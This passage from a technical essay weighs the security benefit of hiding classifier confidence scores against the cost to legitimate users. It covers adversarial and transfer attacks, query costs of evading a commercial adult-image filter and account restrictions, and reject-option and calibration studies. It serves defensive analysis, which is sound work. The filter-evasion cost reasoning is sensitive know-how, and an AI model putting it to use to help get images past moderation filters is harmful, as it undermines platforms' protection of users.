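| Sign-OPT | L2 | 2,873 | 1,528 (53%) |
| HopSkipJump | L2 | 1,752 | 953 (54%) |
| HopSkipJump | L-infinity | 3,591 | 1,789 (50%) |
| RayS | L-infinity | 328 | 244 (74%) |

At least half of the queries were flagged in every attack. Sign-OPT and HopSkipJump send most of their queries to the decision boundary, where about half land on the forbidden side. RayS had a higher share of flagged queries, partly because about two thirds of the changes it tests fail, and a failed change returns the original class. It still had far fewer flagged queries in total than HopSkipJump under the same L-infinity limit.

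Score-based attacks do worse by this measure. They typically start from the original image and use the scores to alter it until the label changes, so nearly every query before the last is flagged. This offsets part of the advantage that scores give an attacker. Debenedetti and colleagues also doubt that any security-critical filter would return its scores.

An attacker can trade flagged queries for unflagged ones. Modified versions of existing attacks made 1.5 to 7.3 times fewer flagged queries, but usually more queries overall. Debenedetti and colleagues compared RayS with their modified version on 200 images against a commercial detector of adult images, counting how many queries each attack needed to reach a median L-infinity distance of 32/255.

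| Attack | Total queries | Flagged queries | Price at $1.50 per 1,000 | Accounts, at seven flagged queries each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RayS | 225 | 172 | $0.34 | 25 |
| Modified RayS | 311 | 79 | $0.47 | 12 |

Queries for ordinary RayS cost slightly less, but it needs twice as many accounts, which are likely to be the larger expense. The account numbers are hypothetical because the detector in this test was a paid classification service that did not penalize flagged images. Debenedetti and colleagues based them on Meta's published policy of restricting an account for one day after seven violations. An attacker could use fewer accounts by waiting for each restriction to end, though further violations bring longer restrictions.

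The changes in this test were also four times as large as those in the ResNet-50 test, and people could notice them. Debenedetti and colleagues suggest that the detector was harder to evade because it accepted only ordinary image files, in which color values are whole numbers. Another possible reason is that a filter has only two answers, whereas an attack on a labeling service can count as a success if it changes the label to a near-synonym.

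The value of the trade depends on how much more a flagged query costs than an ordinary one. Debenedetti and colleagues estimate that it costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much, based on the limits that Facebook and Twitter publish on uploads, posts and violations. At either end of that range, the modified RayS attack is clearly cheaper than the original.

For L2 attacks, the benefit is less clear. On ImageNet, the modified HopSkipJump cut flagged queries by a factor of 1.56 but made about 1,400 times as many unflagged ones. Based on the medians in the table above, that is roughly 340 fewer flagged queries and 1.1 million more unflagged ones. The modification lowers the attacker's total cost only if a flagged query costs at least 3,300 times as much as an unflagged one, and that ratio is within the estimated range. Uploading a million images would itself attract attention on most platforms.

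Providers may also look for suspicious sequences of queries, a risk that neither the total nor the number of flagged queries measures.

### Transfer attacks

A transfer attack can avoid most of these costs because queries to the attacker's own surrogate model are free. The attacker still has to obtain a surrogate that resembles the target closely enough for the attack to transfer.

In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2017), Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues built surrogate models from a service's labels alone. They had the service label a small set of images and trained a surrogate on the results. They then created new images by altering the existing ones in the directions that most changed the surrogate's output, had the service label them, and retrained. After several rounds, they made adversarial examples on the surrogate and submitted them to the service.

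For a digit classifier hosted by MetaMind, 6,400 labels were enough to train a surrogate whose adversarial examples fooled the service 84% of the time. For models hosted by Amazon and Google, 800 labels gave success rates of 96% and 89%. At $1.50 per 1,000 calls, 6,400 labels cost $9.60 and 800 cost $1.20. The attacker pays this once and can then use the surrogate to attack any number of images. RayS needs new queries for each image, 574 on average, so twelve successful attacks would take more than 6,400 queries.

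However, these were small targets. Ilyas and colleagues point out that customers trained their own models on the Google service, whereas Google trained Cloud Vision on large amounts of its own data. Papernot and colleagues had trained the Google model on a small dataset, and the attack was untargeted. Larger models can take far more queries to copy. At Google's prices, the 750 million queries that Yuan and colleagues used to copy a CIFAR-10 model from random noise would cost more than $750,000.

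An attacker who trains a surrogate on a filter's answers still has to make some flagged queries, because the surrogate needs examples of images that the filter blocks. Debenedetti and colleagues raise this problem but don't measure how many flagged queries the training would take.

An attacker who uses publicly available models as surrogates needs no queries before submitting the final image, but succeeds less often, particularly in targeted attacks. Ilyas and colleagues cite a 2017 attack on Clarifai by Liu, Chen, Liu and Song, who built adversarial examples on several ImageNet models at once. Only 18% of their targeted examples worked on the service.

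A few queries can make up for much of this weakness. At 2.9 queries per image, the surrogate-based attack on Google Cloud Vision described earlier would cost less than half a cent per image. Without a larger query budget, surrogates also greatly raised Sign-OPT's success rate in untargeted attacks on CLIP.

Restricting the output barely affects these attacks because the information that guides the search comes from the surrogate. The attacker uses the target at most to check whether an image works, and a label is enough for that. The service has to return a label to be useful to its customers, so hiding scores does not prevent this check.

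Restricting outputs can still increase the number of queries needed to train a surrogate on the target's answers, as it did in Tramèr and colleagues' tests on small models. This matters most for a specialized service whose task no public model performs well. Attackers targeting a general image classifier can download a good surrogate instead of training one.

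## What restricted outputs cost legitimate users

Attackers can make up for hidden scores with extra queries or a surrogate model, but ordinary customers usually send each image once and use whatever output they get. A restriction can therefore hurt honest customers more than attackers. How much customers lose depends on how they use the scores.

### A threshold based on costs

Suppose a grower photographs leaves and sends the pictures to a service that recognizes plant diseases. The grower worries only about blight, which spreads fast. If the service's scores are calibrated, a share p of the leaves with a blight score of p really have blight. Inspecting such a plant is a false positive with probability 1 − p and then costs C_fp. Ignoring it is a false negative with probability p and then costs C_fn. On average, inspecting is at least as cheap when

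(1 − p) · C_fp ≤ p · C_fn

which rearranges to

p ≥ C_fp / (C_fp + C_fn)

Setting a threshold from the costs of the two errors is a special case of the rule in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001), which is to pick the class with the lowest expected cost. If a needless inspection costs $1 and a missed case costs $9, the probability threshold for inspecting is 1/(1 + 9), or 0.1. A threshold of 0.5 is right only when both errors cost the same.

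The table describes 1,000 invented photographs from a service with five classes.

| Photographs | Blight score | Rank of blight | Leaves with blight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.0001 | third or lower | 0 |
| 250 | 0.004 | third or lower | 1 |
| 200 | 0.03 | third or lower | 6 |
| 100 | 0.12 | third | 12 |
| 100 | 0.30 | second | 30 |
| 60 | 0.60 | first | 36 |
| 40 | 0.95 | first | 38 |

With all the scores, the grower inspects every plant that scores at least 0.1 for blight. With top-2 output, the grower inspects every plant that has blight among its top two labels. With label-only output, the grower inspects only the plants labeled "blight", which in this data is equivalent to a threshold of 0.5.

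| Output | Plants inspected | Needless inspections | Missed cases | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All scores | 300 | 184 | 7 | $247 |
| Two decimals | 300 | 184 | 7 | $247 |
| Top 2 | 200 | 96 | 19 | $267 |
| Label only | 100 | 26 | 49 | $467 |

Label-only output nearly doubles the grower's costs. The grower can't fix this by distrusting the labels, because inspecting all 1,000 plants would cost $877.

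Top-2 output avoids most of the loss, even without scores, because blight comes second on many of the doubtful leaves. A top-10 list with scores would always include every class this grower needs to see, because scores sum to one and so at most ten classes can score 0.1 or more.

Rounding to two decimals costs nothing here, but it matters when a rare error is very expensive. If a missed case cost $499, the threshold would be 0.002. A grower with exact scores would then inspect the 250 leaves at 0.004 and skip the 250 at 0.0001, at a total cost of $249. With two decimals, both groups show 0.00, so the grower can't tell them apart and would pay $499 whether they inspected all 500 leaves or none.

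The formula fails if the scores are poorly calibrated. If only 5% of the leaves at 0.12 had blight, inspecting those 100 plants would cost $95 to avoid $45 in losses. Customers who know the outcomes of past cases can correct for this by testing thresholds on their own data. The machine-learning library scikit-learn includes a tool for tuning thresholds to costs. Defenses that alter scores make this correction harder, since they can push individual scores across a threshold even if they improve calibration on average.

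The service could apply the grower's threshold itself and return only the result. But an attacker can recover the hidden score if the threshold is freely adjustable, as the section on language models showed.

### Ranking, combining models and noticing drift

Customers can also use scores to decide which cases to handle first. If the grower has time for only 40 inspections, they can choose the 40 leaves scored at 0.95, of which 38 have blight. With label-only output, the grower has to pick 40 of the 100 flagged leaves at random and finds about 30 cases. Coarse rounding causes a milder form of the same problem. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, advise against sorting scores into a few bins because the order within each bin is lost.

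Customers who use several models can combine their predictions better with scores than with labels alone. Suppose one service scores a photograph at 0.55 for tiger cat and 0.45 for lynx, and another scores it at 0.05 and 0.95. The labels are tied, but the average score is 0.70 for lynx and 0.30 for tiger cat. Rabanser and Papernot compared four ways of ranking predictions by reliability on CIFAR-100, and averaging the outputs of five separately trained networks worked best.

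A change in scores can also reveal drift, which is a change in a model's inputs or performance since the customer first tested it. If the average top score falls from 0.9 to 0.8, the customer has a warning before anyone knows the correct answers. With labels alone, the customer would notice only a change in how often each label appears. But steady scores don't prove that accuracy hasn't fallen. Rabanser and Papernot found that on unfamiliar data, such as cancer images from a different hospital, models more often gave wrong answers with high confidence.

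### The reject option

A customer can also accept only the confident answers and send the rest to a person. This is the reject option, and Chow worked out the best rule for it in 1970. Suppose a wrong answer costs E, a human review costs R and always gives the right answer, and the model's top class has a calibrated score of s. Accepting the answer costs (1 − s) · E on average, so the customer should accept it when

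s ≥ 1 − R/E

If an error costs $20 and a review costs $2, the customer should accept answers that score at least 0.9, but if an error costs $4, a score of 0.5 is enough.

When a model can decline to answer, researchers report its coverage, the share of cases it answers, and its accuracy on those cases. Even with a perfect rule for choosing which cases to answer, a model that is right on a share a of all cases and answers a share c can't exceed an accuracy of a/c on the answered cases, or 100% if c is smaller than a. Geifman and El-Yaniv showed in 2017 that the softmax score is a usable guide for choosing which ImageNet images to answer. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) reports that when the model answered 60% of the images, the correct class was missing from its top five only 2% of the time.

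*Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction in Brain-Tumour MRI Classification* (Alshamlan, 2026) tested the reject option on 1,000 brain scans. The rule withheld a prediction if the top score was below 0.6 or the scores were spread widely over the classes. It withheld 18 predictions, 12 of them wrong. Accuracy rose from 96.6% on all 1,000 scans to 97.8% on the remaining 982, so the error rate fell by a third. Withholding 18 wrong predictions would have raised accuracy to 98.4%. The gain depends on very few images, and Alshamlan did not record which data were used to choose the thresholds, so the estimate may be somewhat optimistic.

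*Confidence-based classification of clinically significant prostate cancer on biparametric MRI* (Hao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger gain in accuracy, from 79.3% to 94.6%, for a model that answered 80.8% of the images. However, only 15% of the rejected predictions were correct. Uncertain predictions should be right about half the time in a two-class task, and reversing every rejected prediction would have made 85% of them correct, which is better than the model did overall. Hao and colleagues also chose their threshold through repeated experiments and had no separate test group, so this gain is weak evidence.

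Higher accuracy on the answered cases can hide the errors that matter most. *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains* reports that a model's accuracy on images of the digestive tract rose from 68.3% to 85.2% when it answered only the quarter it was most confident about. The paper attributes most of the gain to normal images. The model still missed 39% of the abnormal images it answered, and experts had to review the other three quarters of all the images.

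Customers can add a reject option without the operator's help if they receive scores. *Multimodal large language models for bladder tumor detection in cystoscopy* left the model unchanged and set two thresholds on its probability of cancer. Images above the upper threshold counted as malignant, those below the lower one as benign, and those in between went to a doctor.

Chow's rule uses only the top class's score, so it works the same when a service hides all the other scores. But most untargeted score-based attacks also need only that score.

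### Whether people decide better when they see confidence

The examples so far assume that the customer applies a rule to the score. Many customers instead show the score to a person who makes the final decision, and the evidence on whether showing it helps is mixed.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people who worked with an AI system did better than people alone, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. Neither comparison differed significantly between experiments that displayed the system's confidence and those that didn't. The experiments varied widely in tasks and participants, so displaying confidence may still help in some settings and hurt in others.

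A randomized trial by Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), reported in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, found a benefit from a different way of showing uncertainty. The 450 participants named objects in briefly shown photographs, emotions in online comments, or types of names in sentences. One group got no help, another saw the model's top three classes, and the third saw a conformal prediction set, a list that grows longer when the model is less certain. In its basic form, the list includes every class whose score exceeds a cutoff, chosen using labeled examples so that the list contains the correct class as often as desired.

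Participants in the trial did not see scores or the order of the classes. Lists of varying length led to more correct answers than fixed-length lists on all three tasks (59.1% compared with 55.4% for emotions), although they contained the correct class slightly less often. They were also shorter on average, which may explain part of the benefit. Label-only output would have been more useful for the emotions task, since the model's top class was correct 67.2% of the time.

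A list also gives less guidance than a probability when some errors do more harm than others. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out that the best way to use a prediction set is not well defined. A grower who sees "blight" on the list doesn't know whether its score is above 0.1.

Other experiments suggest that displayed confidence affects people's trust in a model more reliably than it helps them spot errors. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reviews several of them. It reports that people accepted high-confidence recommendations more often than low-confidence ones, but Rechkemmer and Yin found that the accuracy people had observed for themselves mattered more. Hedged wording made people accept fewer answers without improving accuracy.

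In *As Confidence Aligns* (2025), participants' confidence in their own decisions moved toward the confidence the AI displayed, and some of this effect remained when they later worked alone. Immediate feedback on their answers weakened the effect. More detail about uncertainty doesn't necessarily help users. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) found that marking uncertainty on individual words in a language model's answers made people agree with the model more often, apparently without helping them find its mistakes.

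Experts can overlook warnings too. In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), five medical experts classified blood cells after being shown a model's prediction and uncertainty score. They agreed with the model in 12 of the 30 responses where its prediction was wrong. The experiment had no comparison group without scores, so it doesn't show whether the scores reduced this error.

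The case for returning scores is therefore stronger when software applies a tested threshold than when a person simply looks at the number.

### What outside auditors lose

An auditor who sees only labels can measure accuracy, compare error rates between groups of people and test robustness with label-only attacks. The auditor cannot measure calibration, because that requires comparing the model's confidence with the results. A label-only audit would give equal ratings to two services that are both right 90% of the time, even if one assigned its errors a confidence of 0.55 and the other 0.99.

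Alshamlan's study shows how much an evaluator loses without individual probabilities. The study had kept no record of them, so Alshamlan could not compute the calibration error or test other thresholds. A common measure of a confidence score is the chance that a correct prediction scores higher than a wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Based on the surviving data, this figure could be anywhere between 0.351 and 0.996.

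Several researchers have argued for more access to model outputs. Rabanser and Papernot warn that a model may decline to answer more often for some groups, and that an institution could claim uncertainty as an excuse to turn away people it doesn't want to serve. They recommend auditing the scores for misleading patterns and reporting results separately for sensitive groups. An auditor who sees only "uncertain" can't check whether the score was really low. Chen, Huang and colleagues argue that a deployed model must indicate when it is likely to be wrong, so their defense alters scores instead of hiding them. Finlayson and colleagues and Chauvin want token probabilities for outside monitoring of language models.

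Providers' main reason against wider access is theft, the risk that led OpenAI and Google to restrict their interfaces in 2024.

A query limit could let auditors test a large model's calibration while making the model harder to copy. With 1,000 images at a stated confidence of 90%, an auditor can measure the actual accuracy to within about one percentage point, so 10,000 images are enough for a useful calibration test. Carlini and colleagues needed far more queries than that to copy the last layer of even a small OpenAI model. The limit would not protect very simple models, since Tramèr and colleagues copied a logistic regression with an average of 41 queries. It would also still allow score-based attacks on at least a few images.

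### Confidence bands

An operator can replace the score with a level such as high, medium or low. The payment company Stripe does this in Radar, its fraud detection service. According to Stripe's *Transaction risk prevention*, each payment gets a risk score from 0 to 99, where 65 or more means elevated risk and 75 or more means high risk by default. Only customers on certain plans can see the score.

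Bands preserve a rough order of priority, and their value depends on where the cutoffs fall. If the plant service labeled blight scores below 0.1 "low", the grower could inspect everything else and pay $247, as with full scores. If "low" ended at 0.2, the cost would be $267. No single set of cutoffs suits every customer. Stripe advises card issuers to test the score on their own data. Its example is an issuer that finds payments scoring above 20 particularly risky even though their level is "normal". An issuer that saw only the level couldn't find this out.

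Stripe's *Supported attributes* notes that businesses can move the Radar cutoffs. This restores much of what the bands remove, but adjustable cutoffs can leak scores in the same way as an adjustable threshold.

Reporting confidence in bands gives an attacker back the edges between them, which are as useful as the points where a rounded score changes. Three bands have only two edges, so the nearest edge is usually farther from the original image than the nearest change in a two-decimal score, but it may still be much closer than the decision boundary.

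The danger also depends on who sees the output. Stripe shows the risk level to the business, while a fraudster with a stolen card usually learns only whether the payment went through. Hiding the score from the business adds little protection unless the fraudster also controls a business account.

### Scores for verified customers

Google's reCAPTCHA estimates how likely a website visitor is to be legitimate, but it gives new customers less detailed scores. Google Cloud's *Interpret assessments for websites* describes 11 score levels from 0.0 to 1.0, of which a new customer sees only four: 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9. Adding a billing account triggers an automatic security review and gives access to all 11.

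A website that receives only four confidence levels can place its threshold in three positions, compared with ten for a verified customer. Even verified customers get no more than one decimal place. Small customers who can't or won't complete the review lose the most.

An attacker who passes the review, or takes over an account that has passed it, can see the detailed scores again. For example, a bot writer could register a website and use its scores to improve the bots. Price is hardly an obstacle, since Google Cloud includes 10,000 free assessments in its first paid tier. The review may still deter attackers because it ties their queries to a billing account, which the provider can investigate and close. Unverified attackers can still use the coarse levels, labels or surrogate models.

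### Abstention by the service

The operator can also apply the reject option itself by returning "uncertain" when the top score is too low. Customers can then send these cases to human reviewers without seeing any scores.

Suppose the plant service abstains when its top score is below 0.7, and the top score is 0.6 on the 260 leaves with blight scores of 0.12, 0.30 or 0.60. The service then abstains on all 260. If the grower inspects them along with the 40 leaves labeled "blight", the cost is $247, the same as with full scores.

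But the service has no information about which uncertainties matter to the grower. It might also abstain on 100 of the leaves with a blight score of 0.03 because it can't distinguish rust from mildew. Inspecting those leaves finds three more cases of blight but adds 97 needless inspections, and the total cost rises to $317, still much less than the $467 with labels alone.

A fixed abstention threshold also can't suit every customer. By Chow's rule, the customer who loses $20 per error needs a threshold of 0.9, and the one who loses $4 needs 0.5. If both get a threshold of 0.7, the first receives answers that a person should have reviewed, and the second pays for reviews that cost more than the errors they prevent.

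Abstention gives the attacker a new boundary, where the answer changes between a label and "uncertain". That boundary is often closer to the original image than the decision boundary. Abstention still makes targeted attacks harder, but an attacker who only wants to avoid a correct label may settle for "uncertain". The protection then depends on whether the customer has a person review images marked "uncertain".
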